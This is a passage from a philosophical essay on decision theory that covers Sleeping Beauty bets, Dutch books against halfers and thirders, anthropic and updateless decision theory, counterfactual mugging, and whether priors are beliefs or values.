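Judged by Sunday's standard, thirding works with CDT and halfing works with EDT. Both pairs allow once for Beauty's waking twice after tails. A thirder who follows CDT allows for it in her credence, and a halfer who follows EDT allows for it in the results she expects from her choice. A thirder who follows EDT allows for it twice, and a halfer who follows CDT doesn't allow for it at all. So we can't use bets to decide between 1/2 and 1/3 unless we have already chosen a decision rule. Similarly, seeing Beauty pay 2/3 doesn't tell an observer which credence and decision theory she has. Armstrong (2011) points out in *Anthropic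 decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that we can't deduce either one from her actions independently of the other.

### Bets that guarantee a loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes one that Christopher Hitchcock devised against halfers. On Sunday, a bookmaker charges Beauty 15 for a bet that pays 30 on tails. At each awakening, he charges her 10 for a bet that pays 20 on heads. A halfer who follows CDT considers each bet fair and would be keen to accept it on slightly better terms. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and wins 10. If it lands tails, she wins 15 and loses 10 twice, so she loses 5 overall in either case.

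A halfer who follows EDT turns down the bet she gets on waking, because she values it at 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5. Halfers can therefore blame CDT for the loss. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing by arguing that CDT is the wrong decision theory for the problem. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* instead defends it by arguing that being open to a Dutch book doesn't show a halfer to be irrational.

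Hitchcock also showed how easy it is to construct an unfair Dutch book. On Sunday, the bookmaker charges 15 for a bet that pays 30 on heads, and on Monday he charges 20 for one that pays 30 on tails. A thirder who accepts both loses 5 however the coin lands. But the bookmaker has to know that it is Monday, because if he also sold her the second bet on Tuesday, she would gain 5 on tails. If she knew that he made this offer only on Mondays, she could infer the day from the offer. Hitchcock's book against halfers doesn't have this flaw, since the bookmaker could go to sleep and lose his memory along with her.

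In 2010 Briggs proved that thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT are both safe from fair Dutch books in problems like Beauty's. Suppose a bet brings in X in a possible world W, in which she wakes N times, and her credence in W was P(W) on Sunday. A halfer who follows EDT multiplies the winnings by N, because she expects to accept the bet N times. A thirder who follows CDT has a credence in W proportional to P(W) × N. Both accept the bet when

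Σ P(W) × N × X > 0

Briggs also gave a Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT. For example, on Sunday Beauty accepts a bet that wins 17 on heads and loses 14 on tails. At each awakening, she is offered a bet that loses 19 on heads and wins 6 on tails. Counting the 6 from both tails awakenings, she values this at 2/3 × 12 − 1/3 × 19, or about 1.67, so she accepts. She then loses 2 overall whichever way the coin lands.

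### Rooms of different colours

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer drops this assumption and finds a Dutch book against followers of EDT that works whether they are halfers or thirders.

In his case, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. If she wakes in a white room, it could be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. She wakes twice whatever happens, so halfers and thirders should agree that these three possibilities are equally likely. Her credence that the second coin landed "opposite" is therefore 2/3, and by symmetry it is also 2/3 if she wakes in a black room.

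On Sunday, a bookmaker charges her 20 for a bet that pays 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he charges her 24 for a bet that pays 33 if the coin landed "opposite". If the coin lands "grey", she gains 22 and loses 24. If it lands "opposite", she loses 20 and gains 9 twice. If she accepts every bet, she loses 2 either way.

A follower of CDT in the white room values the bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and turns it down. A follower of EDT reasons that the colour of the paint doesn't affect how she thinks, so if she accepts here, she also accepts in the black room. She values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts. Her mistake, according to Conitzer, is to rely on a biased sample of black rooms. She counts her winnings in a black room when the second coin lands "opposite", but being in a white room has ruled out the case where she would lose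 in one, a black room on Monday followed by a grey one.

Beauty could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this implausible, because if we see Kim being kind to somebody on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. And if Beauty doubts the connection, we can add to the case that a brain scan has shown her that the colour of the room doesn't influence her decisions.

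Amnesia isn't essential either. Conitzer describes two women, White and Black, who think alike and share a bank account. White wakes when the original Beauty would have woken in a white room, and Black when she would have woken in a black one. If both follow EDT and try to increase the account's balance, they lose 2 for certain.

Halfers and thirders have the same credences in this case, so changing from one to the other won't prevent the loss, which comes from combining EDT with updating on the colour of the room. An updateless follower of EDT would compare policies on Sunday, find that buying in both white and black rooms has an expected value of 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3, and decide against it.

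### Caring about the other awakening

So far Beauty has wanted to make as much money as possible in total, and Armstrong shows that the price she should pay depends on this. Suppose she cares instead about her average gain per awakening, so that two awakenings that each gain £1 are no better than one. On Sunday, a policy of buying would then be worth 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x to her, so she would pay no more than 1/2. She now bets as people expect a halfer to, although only her values have changed.

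Armstrong therefore suggests that we stop asking what Beauty's credence should be when she wakes, and ask directly what she should do. His anthropic decision theory uses only her credence in the coin before the experiment, her utilities, and the fact that her awakenings choose alike. If we repeat the earlier calculations with average concern, we get:

| Decision rule and credence in heads | Highest price with total concern | Highest price with average concern |
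|---|---|---|
| CDT, 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| EDT, 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| EDT, 1/3 | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| CDT, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Best policy chosen on Sunday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Thirding with CDT and halfing with EDT still match the best policy. But an observer who sees Beauty pay 2/3 now has three possible explanations, because Beauty might also be a thirder who follows EDT and cares about the average.

Selfishness is harder to define than it seems. Suppose Beauty does not exist on Sunday. If a coin then lands heads, a machine creates either Beauty or Snow White, with an equal chance of each. If it lands tails, the machine creates both. The two are exactly alike, and each can buy a ticket that costs x and pays 1 if the coin landed tails. If being selfish means that Beauty cares only about her own body, she gets −x in a quarter of cases, nothing in the quarter where only Snow White exists, and 1 − x in the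 remaining half, so she pays up to 2/3. If it means that she cares about whoever has a mind like hers when there is only one such person, but only about herself when there are two, she also counts the loss when only Snow White exists, so she pays up to 1/2.

People with average concern must also decide whom to include in the average. If Beauty includes one person outside the experiment, her highest price rises from 1/2 to 4/7, and if she includes a hundred, it rises to about 0.66. Armstrong compares this to a familiar problem for halfers, whose credences can depend on which other observers they count as like themselves. In his theory, the question is instead whom she cares about.

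To extend the theory to agents who aren't exactly alike, Armstrong uses what he calls self-confirming linkings. A linking is a claim about which combinations of choices two agents could make, and it is self-confirming if it comes true when both believe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the belief that both players will choose alike is self-confirming because it leads both to cooperate. The belief that they will choose differently leads both to defect, which makes it false. An agent who follows Armstrong's theory adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same. He admits that agents who differ would also need to agree on how to divide their gains.

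We can therefore work out what Beauty should do without settling whether she should be a halfer or a thirder, but only by making assumptions about how to choose. Armstrong assumes that she can bind her later selves to a plan she makes on Sunday. For selfish agents, he also assumes that two problems call for the same choice if they offer the same combinations of linked choices and the same results. He accepts that a follower of CDT could object that this brings in evidential reasoning. Beauty might also want to know whether it is Tuesday even if she has no bet to make.

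### Changing beliefs to suit the rule

Armstrong does without self-locating beliefs, whereas Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) try to use them. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, they keep CDT and look for self-locating beliefs that would lead its followers to the policy that is best beforehand, judged by what one should expect given that one adopts it.

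In Newcomb's problem, the woman might think that she is a simulation the predictor is running to find out what she will do. If she is, taking one box causes him to put the million in it. If her credence in being the simulation is 1/2, taking one box is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 more to her than taking both, so she takes one even though she follows CDT.

This also works for a predictor who is right only 75 per cent of the time. Suppose he tosses a coin and fills the opaque box at random if it lands heads, but simulates her if tails. Like Beauty, she then chooses once after heads and twice after tails. A halfer should have a credence of 1/4 in being the simulation, and a thirder 1/3. Cooper and colleagues adopt a general form of thirding, where an agent's credence in being in a situation is proportional to how many times she should expect it to occur. In 1997 Michele Piccione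 and Ariel Rubinstein showed that when only exact copies of the agent make choices that depend on hers, CDT with this kind of thirding always allows the best policy.

Other people's choices can depend on hers in more complicated ways. Cooper and colleagues imagine twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora chooses twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea can randomise. She thinks if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

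This is exactly how Theodora would behave if, each time, she simulated Dorothea three times and did what the majority of the simulations did with probability 5/6, and the opposite otherwise. There would then be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea has a credence of 6/7 in being a simulation. If she follows CDT, she can settle on any policy that still looks best to her when she expects to follow it. There are three:

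| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | about 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | about 2.19 |

These three policies include both the best one available to her and the worst, which is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36. The simulations let CDT justify the best policy but give her no reason to choose it over the other two.

The same paper also gives a method that doesn't mention simulations. For each agent or predictor whose behaviour depends on Dorothea's, it assigns a weight, ρ, which reflects how strongly that behaviour responds to a small change in her policy. Her credence in being in one of that agent's situations is then proportional to

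ρ × the expected number of times the situation occurs

Different sets of weights satisfy the definition, so the method doesn't single out one set of beliefs. It also requires the other agents' behaviour to change smoothly with hers. A predictor breaks this condition if it rewards her when she is certain to take one box, but not when she is 99.9 per cent likely to. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with a sudden jump, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make CDT compatible with the best policy. By "reasonable" they mean roughly that she has some credence in being each exact copy of herself that might exist, and none in being in a situation that can't occur. They also show that their results can fail if an agent's random choices at different times aren't independent.

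Cooper and colleagues require self-locating beliefs not to depend on what the agent wants, which keeps beliefs separate from values. It is less clear that they also keep beliefs separate from the decision rule. A predictor might have studied only the woman's genes and never simulated anybody. They suggest that she should perhaps still think she might be his prediction, because it is bound to match what she does. But then she believes this because of how his prediction depends on her choice. A follower of EDT considers the same dependence when she evaluates her acts, so it now enters through the woman's beliefs about who she is instead of through the supposition rule.

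### Beliefs first, bets afterwards

DiGiovanni (*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, 2024) thinks it is a mistake to choose self-locating beliefs by their effect on bets. He defends following EDT while updating on one's location, as thirders do, even though someone who does both would pay up to 4/5 for Beauty's ticket, which is more than the best policy allows.

If followers of EDT should be halfers and followers of CDT should be thirders, someone unsure which theory is right would have to adjust her credence in heads to reflect how much she trusts each. She might also have to adjust it if she became less selfish. DiGiovanni can think of no other subject where our beliefs about the world should depend in this way on how we think we ought to act.

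DiGiovanni also denies that these agents have to accept a sure loss. If Beauty can commit on Sunday, she sees that taking both of Briggs's bets would cost her money, and commits to taking only the first. If she can't, when she wakes she thinks tails is more likely than heads, so the bet on offer looks good to her. He sees no reason for her to refuse it just because she would have wanted to on Sunday. Someone who thinks choices must always fit the best earlier plan will disagree, but that is a view about how to choose.

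His opponents can't claim that halfing always gives followers of EDT the best policy, because halfers also choose badly in Conitzer's coloured rooms case. DiGiovanni adds a case with ten people. God picks one of them at random and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, only that person gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, everybody does. Each person in a red jacket can accept a deal that pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Suppose a woman who cares only about her own money sees that she has a red jacket. If her credence in heads stays at 1/2, she values the deal at $2 and accepts. Before the toss, she would have valued a policy of accepting at 0.05 × 5 − 0.5 × 1, an expected loss of 25 cents. If she updates on having the jacket, her credence in heads falls to 1/11 and she refuses.

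The strongest case against him uses a more ordinary kind of evidence. Paul Christiano imagines betting on a mathematical statement he gives a credence of 1/2, after a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time says it is true. He thinks he should bet at odds that match a probability of 99 per cent. But suppose many people like him have calculators, and he cares equally about all their winnings. If the statement is true, 99 per cent of them see the same answer and bet as he does, and if it is false, only 1 per cent do. A follower of EDT who has already updated to 99 per cent also takes into account how many people bet as she does. This raises the odds from 99:1 to 9,801:1, so she bets as if the probability were about 99.99 per cent.

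One reader of DiGiovanni's essay compares combining thirding with EDT to making purple paint. You can add the red before the blue or after it, but if you do both, you don't get purple. DiGiovanni answers that the two do different jobs, since thirding is about what the world is like and EDT is about what to do. That is a fair answer if beliefs have a standard of their own. It also means accepting that an agent with the right beliefs and the right rule may bet at odds that nobody would have chosen beforehand.

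It isn't obvious what that standard would be for Beauty. Running more experiments wouldn't help, because halfers and thirders already agree that the coin lands heads in half the experiments, and that a third of the awakenings occur in those experiments. As Armstrong points out, the well-calibrated credence in heads is 1/2 if we count experiments and 1/3 if we count awakenings.

Still, people can argue about her credence without mentioning bets. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, imagines that Beauty has dreams, and that while she is dreaming her credence in heads is 1/2. When she learns that she is awake today, her credence in heads should fall, because she is more likely to wake on a given day if the coin landed tails. If she thought while dreaming that Monday and Tuesday were equally likely whichever way the coin landed, waking rules out Tuesday after heads. That leaves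 three equal possibilities, so her credence in heads becomes 1/3. Ackermans uses only principles of rationality that halfers like Lewis accept. A double halfer could still reject the way Beauty updates, but two people who follow the same decision rule could disagree about that, because it is a question about how to learn from evidence.

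## If an agent does not act on updated beliefs, is its prior a belief or a value?

Evidence normally affects what a person does by changing her credences. But an updateless agent keeps using her prior, the credences she had before she observed anything, to compare policies, even when she knows that many of the possibilities it allowed for didn't happen. This makes it hard to see why we should call the prior a belief.

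### Paying for a coin that has already landed

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a predictor who never lies or makes mistakes, tells a woman that he tossed a fair coin and it landed tails, so he is asking her for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, but only if he had predicted that she would pay after tails. She will never meet him again.

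Before the toss, a policy of paying would have had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for a policy of refusing. She could have committed herself to paying by signing a contract to lose $1,000 if she refused. But she hears about the offer only after the coin has landed, when paying just costs her $100.

If she acts on what she has learned and is sure that she isn't Omega's simulation of her, she refuses to pay whether she follows CDT or EDT. Paying won't cause her to get $10,000, and since she knows the coin landed tails, paying isn't evidence that she will get it either. So, unlike in Newcomb's problem, her choice doesn't depend on her supposition rule.

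One reader of Nesov's post offers a more ordinary case. You are out when a raffle seller comes to your door with his last two tickets, one of which will win $10,000. A neighbour spends $100 on one for you, and it loses. Another reader thinks you owe the neighbour the $100. But you may also want to repay him to stay friends and encourage similar favours, and Nesov excludes such reasons by making Omega's offer unique.

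In a symmetrical version, Omega asks the agent for $100 however the coin lands, then gives her $10,000 if he predicts that she would also have paid after the opposite result. Someone who always pays gets $9,900 for certain, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. Refusing therefore seems to be a mistake, but the case doesn't isolate the effect of updating, because a follower of EDT who has updated would pay too. Her paying after heads is good evidence that she would have paid after tails.

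### How an updateless agent chooses

Wei Dai described updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He treats each possible world as a computer program that runs the agent's decision procedure at certain points. The procedure takes everything the agent remembers and observes as input and returns a choice.

The agent starts with a list of worlds, each with a fixed weight from her prior. For each choice she could make, she works out how every world would go, including worlds where somebody only predicts her choice. She multiplies the utility of each result by the weight of its world and adds up the products. She then makes the choice with the highest total.

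| | Heads (weight 0.5) | Tails (weight 0.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Omega tells her that the coin landed tails, she doesn't reduce the weight of heads to zero, so she pays.

In most situations she behaves as if she had updated. Dai's example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, she states a probability that the ball will be red, and her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour that comes up. Suppose the first ball is red. The worlds where it was white keep their weight, but her next answer doesn't affect her score in them, so she can ignore them. The worlds where it was red have half the total weight, and the second ball is also red in 4/9 of that half. Her best answer is therefore 4/9, the same as if she had conditionalised.

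She can't ignore the heads world when Omega asks for money, because what she gets there depends on her answer here. Yet she knows the coin landed tails, and if a bystander offered her a separate bet on the toss, she would bet on tails at any odds. So she treats tails as certain when she bets with the bystander, but still gives heads a weight of one half when she decides whether to pay Omega.

Worlds she knows aren't actual can also count against paying. Another reader of Nesov's post imagines No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anybody he predicts would refuse Omega. If her prior gave probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p. She pays only if p was below about 0.33, even though she has now met Omega and knows that No-mega isn't coming.

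*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes this theory alongside Dai's improved version. In the original, the agent chooses a response to the input she has received, while in the improved version she chooses her responses to all possible inputs together. This helps if, for example, two copies of her wake in rooms of different colours and win a prize only if they leave by different doors. Each copy needs to follow a joint plan, such as "left from the red room, right from the blue", rather than just find the best door for her own room.

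### A prior as a measure of caring

The essay *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the two weights of 0.5 come from. Nesov specifies that the coin is deterministic, so calling it fair doesn't explain them. Somebody who had known exactly how Omega would toss it would have started out certain of tails, and would refuse to pay. An updateless agent therefore needs some way to decide how much knowledge to leave out of her prior.

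In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai compares four accounts of what the weights mean. In the first, only one world is real, and the weights express our beliefs about which one it is. In the second, all possible worlds are real, and the weights express our beliefs about which one we are in. In the third, some worlds are more real than others, and the weights express how real each one is. In the fourth, all possible worlds are real, and the weights express how much we care about each.

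Dai's main worry is that any prior looks arbitrary. It should represent total ignorance, but any set of weights favours some worlds over others. One well-known proposal gives more weight to worlds that a shorter computer program could produce, but which programs are shorter depends on the choice of programming language. An agent needs a reason for favouring some worlds on the first three accounts, but may not need one on the fourth, since we usually allow people to have arbitrary values. Dai leans towards the fourth for this reason and because it suits updateless agents, but he admits that it may only add another hard problem to those we already have about values.

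Some philosophers of quantum mechanics hold a similar view. If every possible result of a measurement occurs on some branch of the universe, then the probabilities an agent uses in her decisions could represent how much she cares about each branch.

Dai's proposal makes sense of the woman who pays Omega. She can be certain that the coin didn't land heads and still give a weight of one half to what happens in a world where it did.

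Treating her prior as a measure of how much she cares also makes it very hard to criticise. Suppose she refuses to pay because her weight for heads is 0.005. The weighted value of paying is then 0.005 × 10,000 − 0.995 × 100 = −49.5, so refusing follows the updateless rule. If the weight is a belief, we can tell her that she is wrong about fair coins. If it measures how much she cares, she can agree that the coin is fair and reply that worlds where it lands heads don't matter much to her.

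A reader of Dai's essay objects that a creationist and an atheist would then differ only in taste, and that we might as well adopt a prior on which everything turns out well. Dai replies that we don't choose what we care about, just as we don't decide to give every outcome infinite utility. He asks whether the reader would start spending his money on lottery tickets if he learned that all possible worlds are real. If not, the reader may already care more about simple, orderly worlds. The reader agrees that this is a good point, but he remembers that wishful thinking failed when he tried it as a younger man, and that still seems to him to be evidence about the world he lives in.

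Dai's reply explains why people don't adopt convenient priors, but it doesn't show that someone who had one would be mistaken. We could still find errors in how she got from her weights to her choice, or object to the weights on moral grounds. If an engineer gave almost no weight to worlds where her bridge collapses, we could call her callous, but most of us would also want to say that she is wrong about the bridge.

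In its general form, Dai's theory starts with a single utility function rather than a prior. The function ranks complete lists of what happens in every world. We can divide it into a weight for each world and a utility for what happens there only if what the agent wants in one world doesn't depend on what happens in the others. Suppose somebody wants a certain symphony to exist in at least one world. She cares whether a composer writes it in this world only if nobody writes it in any other, so no set of weights represents what she wants.

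When the division is possible, only the product of weight and utility affects her choices, as with the stallholder's two descriptions. We could try to find out the stallholder's credence in rain by comparing it with how often it rains. That doesn't help here if the weights measure how much she cares, because they aren't meant to match how often anything happens.

### Doing the right thing in the actual world

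We can also describe an updateless agent as caring only about the actual world. On this description, she resembles a deontologist, who judges an act by whether it is right and not by its consequences. She ranks acts by a fixed formula, and the right act is the one that ranks highest. The formula contains numbers that look like probabilities of other worlds, but she uses them only to calculate which act is right.

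Such numbers might come from the person who builds the agent. Suppose he will receive all its winnings, knows that it might meet Omega, and thinks heads and tails equally likely. He should then build it to pay. The 0.5 is his belief about a future toss. When the agent later learns that the coin landed tails, the 0.5 is still in its formula, but it is no longer anybody's belief.

An agent who cares about other worlds and an agent who cares only about acting rightly in this one make the same choices, but they differ in what they lose by paying. The first sacrifices something in this world for the sake of another. The second sacrifices nothing, because giving up the $100 was the right act and acting rightly is all she wants. For the same reason, Omega couldn't make her sacrifice anything by demanding utility instead of money.

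That result should make us suspicious, because we could describe the follower of any decision rule as wanting only to do what the rule prescribes. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly constructed a reward function that rewards a person for following whatever policy he already has. Since such a description fits every agent, it isn't evidence that an updateless agent values right action. It may still help us imagine what paying would be like for somebody who does value it.

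### Stepping back from one's values

An updateless agent, as usually described, evaluates policies using her earlier credences but her present utility function. Richard Ngo finds this combination suspicious. He asks how she knows what she cares about if she goes back to a point where she doesn't know who or where she is. Johannes Treutlein had already argued in 2018 that UDT is updateless about an agent's utility function as well as the world.

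Even an agent whose values never change may have to give up a great deal. Suppose a woman wants as many paperclips as possible, in any world, but lives in one where paperclips are hard to make and lollipops are easy. She has enough materials for one paperclip. A man who loves lollipops truthfully tells her that if paperclips had been easy to make and lollipops hard, he would have given her the materials for ten paperclips, but only if she would give him all her materials in the actual world. If she gives the two worlds equal weight, she gives him her materials, because ten paperclips in the other world outweigh one in this world.

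An agent that is also updateless about its values may have to serve values that aren't its own. *Geometric UDT* considers an agent that doesn't know whether it will turn out to value puppies or rainbows. Suppose the two possibilities have equal weight, and that in each world the agent can make puppies, worth 90 by puppy-loving values, or rainbows, worth 100 by rainbow-loving values.

| Policy | Each set of values counts only its own world | Each set of values counts both worlds |
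|---|---|---|
| Make whatever it turns out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |

If each set of values counts only what happens in its own world, the agent's best policy is to find out what it values and make that. But if each set counts what happens in both worlds, the best policy is always to make rainbows, even after the agent discovers that it loves puppies.

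Many human values extend to other worlds. Someone who has come to think cruelty to animals is wrong will usually say it would still have been wrong if she had grown up enjoying it.

The figures in the last column also depend on how we compare the two sets of values. If we doubled the numbers for puppies, the best policy would be to always make puppies. An agent's utility function has no fixed scale, which also makes it harder to find a compromise between value systems.

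A comment on *Geometric UDT* distinguishes two interpretations of the half-and-half mixture. If the mixture is the agent's actual preference, the commenter agrees that the agent should make only rainbows. If it instead expresses the agent's credences about its true values, the agent could reasonably want to find out what those values are before giving up on puppies. So the question of whether a weight is a belief or a value also applies to weights on values.

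Ngo suggests that an agent who returns to her earlier credences should also return to her earlier preferences, including those about how her values should develop. She would then choose, together, the policy and the way of learning values that best satisfy those preferences. For example, a woman might return to what she wanted at fifteen, which could include becoming wiser. Those preferences might require her to change her present utility function, but Ngo doubts that this is any stranger than requiring her to change her policy.

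One reply is that this adds nothing new. If the agent settles at the start how she will learn her values, then her later conclusions about them are just more observations, and she is an ordinary updateless agent with her earliest utility function. The person who makes this reply doesn't think it describes people well, because our values and concepts develop together. If Ngo is right, an updateless agent gets both her prior and her values from an earlier self, and there is no more reason to exempt one from later revision than the other.

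### Why would she have a utility function?

Nesov has a more basic doubt about whether updateless agents have any reason to maximise expected utility. The usual arguments for doing so appeal to consistency between an agent's choices. For example, a cycle of trades can leave an agent poorer even though no single trade is foolish. An agent who makes many separate choices has reason to avoid such conflicts, and if her preferences satisfy the axioms, one utility function can represent them all.

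An updateless agent makes only one choice, of a complete policy, so she has no other choices for it to conflict with. Her individual acts need not look coherent. If she wants money, giving Omega $100 for nothing seems absurd, and makes sense only as part of a policy. On Nesov's view, an agent who becomes updateless therefore loses her original reason for having a utility function.

The essay *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) quotes Scott Garrabrant making a similar argument in 2022. As far as Garrabrant knows, every argument for utility assumes that when you observe something, you stop caring about the worlds where you would have observed something else. The essay connects this with Hammond's theorem, which requires an agent to treat the same remaining problem the same way however she reached it. An updateless agent violates this requirement because she gives $100 to Omega but would refuse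 a stranger who asked for $100 without any coin toss, although paying leads to the same result in both cases.

She could therefore score whole policies with Buchak's risk function instead of averaging their utilities. With r(p) = p², paying Omega scores −100 + 0.25 × 10,100 = 2,425, so she would still pay. In Allais's lottery, she would plan to take the million and stick to that plan after learning that her ticket was one of the first eleven.

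An updateless agent can still satisfy the independence axiom when she compares policies, as a reader of the essay points out, but Nesov argues only that nothing obliges her to. We might look for an obligation by asking what she would choose if some policies were unavailable, and checking whether her answers are consistent. Nesov replies that she never faces those choices. That doesn't seem enough to dismiss the test, since nobody faces all the choices that the axioms mention. Also, if she preferred one policy to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, she would have no best policy among them to choose. But this gives her a reason to rank policies consistently, not to rank them by expected utility. If she ranks them in some other way, we may not be able to separate a prior from a utility function.

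### Values that refer to oneself

In a later essay, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai says he is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track. One problem he lists concerns indexical values, which are values that refer to oneself, such as caring more about one's own pain than anybody else's.

Suppose a machine copies a woman in her sleep and labels the two resulting women A and B. A can press a button that gives her $1 and costs B $10. Before seeing her label, each woman thinks she is equally likely to be A or B. A policy that whoever is A presses the button has an expected value for her of 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $10 = −$4.50, so she would like to rule it out. But once A sees her label, she wants to press the button if she cares only about herself.

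If A is updateless, she leaves the button alone, as she would if she cared equally about both women. Dai says that UDT avoids the conflict only by assuming that agents have no indexical values. Its utility functions rank histories of worlds, and nothing in such a history identifies one of the people in it as "me". People do seem to have indexical values, and Dai doesn't know how an updateless theory should treat them.

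Dai has a related doubt about beliefs such as Sleeping Beauty's. UDT treats apparent differences in how agents form beliefs about who and when they are as differences in preference. Dai asks whether that is right and, if so, where the preferences come from. A person can usually say whether she cares more about her friends than about strangers, but it is much less clear that anybody has a view on how much to care about each of her own possible awakenings, independent of her beliefs about them.

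An agent who conditionalises avoids many of these problems. Suppose two women start with credences in heads of 0.5 and 0.005, and both learn that the coin landed tails. If they update, both refuse to pay Omega despite their different priors. If they are updateless, one pays and the other doesn't, and no further evidence about the coin will make them agree. The case for treating a prior as a measure of caring is much stronger for the updateless pair, because only they still have to decide how much the heads world matters. But even when an agent updates, we can't recover her prior from her choices alone, just as we couldn't recover the stallholder's.

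## By what test should the line be drawn?

Whether a prior looks like a value or a belief depends on the test we use. It looks like a value if we ask whether any evidence will change how a person uses it, and like a belief if we ask what she would have predicted before seeing any evidence. Philosophers rarely state their test for telling beliefs, values and decision rules apart, but the arguments about risk, causes, location and priors rely on at least five, which sometimes give different answers.

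### Can evidence correct it?

Most people think a belief can be mistaken in a way that a value can't. This suggests that something is a belief if evidence can correct it, and otherwise a value or part of the decision rule.

Wei Dai points out in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* that a lot can depend on where the line between beliefs and values is drawn. In Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, a very powerful AI would act on what an idealised humanity would want. The AI would replace people's false beliefs with true ones but treat their values with much more respect. Suppose a man refuses to fly. If he overestimates how often planes crash, the AI would correct him and conclude that he wants to fly. If he hates being shut in, it would accept his refusal. But he may know the crash rate and feel fine in a cabin, and refuse because he gives extra weight to the worst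 outcome. Evidence about planes won't change that weight, so it isn't a belief. The test doesn't show whether it is a value or part of his decision rule, because evidence corrects neither.

The test also has trouble with values that people seem to learn. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) imagine an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange together. At first they think any gain for one must be a loss for the other. Then they talk, and it turns out that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

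London and Mohseni prove that this kind of reflection pays on average. Suppose the arborist values "divide the orange" at 5, because she suspects there are two ways of dividing it, one worth 7 to her and one worth 3, and thinks she is equally likely to end up with either. If she agrees to a division now, she gets 5 on average. If she first works out what the two ways are, she can ask for the one worth 7. More generally, let u₁ and u₂ be the values she would give the two finer options after reflection, and q her credence that she would end up with the first if she didn't distinguish them. Then

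E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[qu₁ + (1 − q)u₂]

as long as she thinks u₁ and u₂ might differ. The right-hand side is what the undivided option is worth to her now. London and Mohseni assume that she doesn't expect reflection to raise or lower that figure on average, just as a rational person doesn't expect evidence to move her credence in a particular direction. If reflecting has a cost, she should stop when the next round would probably gain her less than it costs.

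London and Mohseni conclude that a rational agent should refine her values before she maximises anything, and should treat her utilities as "hypotheses about one's options and values". Treating utilities as hypotheses makes them begin to look like beliefs, although the arborist wanted seeds all along and discovered a way of getting them. Likewise, a person torn between honesty and compassion may find a way of telling the truth that is both kinder and more honest than staying silent, and so never have to decide how much honesty is worth. The agents London and Mohseni describe correct beliefs about what their existing values favour, and the account deliberately leaves out cases in which somebody comes to want different things.

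Somebody who used to enjoy cruelty to animals and now thinks it wrong is a harder case. She will probably say she was mistaken, although it is difficult to name any observation that showed it. We can accept her description and count her old view as a false belief, or apply the test and count it as a value she no longer has.

### Does it bind people with any ends?

The essay *Realism and Rationality* describes decision theories as claims about how to respond to uncertainty, not about what ends to pursue. A causal decision theorist can measure value by a person's desires, by her future welfare or by the welfare of every conscious being, and use the same theory in each case. So we might say that decision theory consists of the rules every rational agent must follow, whatever she wants. This would explain how we can criticise a stranger's planning without sharing her goals.

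This test is too broad. On the orthodox view, everybody must conditionalise, so conditionalisation passes the test even though it is a rule for forming beliefs. We could exclude such rules by counting only rules about choice.

Attitudes to risk are harder to classify. The same essay describes a dying man who cares only about pleasure and pain. Someone offers him a deal: he endures a year of certain torture for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop. The expected pleasure exactly balances the torture, so the tiny chance of a lollipop gives the offer a positive expected value. If expected utility theory binds everyone, he has to accept. If Buchak is right that the weight he gives to the worst outcomes is up to him, he may refuse. His attitude to risk then doesn't bind every rational agent, so by this test it falls outside decision theory.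 Yet it isn't one of his ends either, since he still wants only pleasure and the absence of pain.

### Would she keep it if she could rewrite herself?

If a woman's decision rule requires her to replace it with another, we may doubt that she should have been using it. This suggests that her decision theory is the rule she would keep if she could change anything about how she decides.

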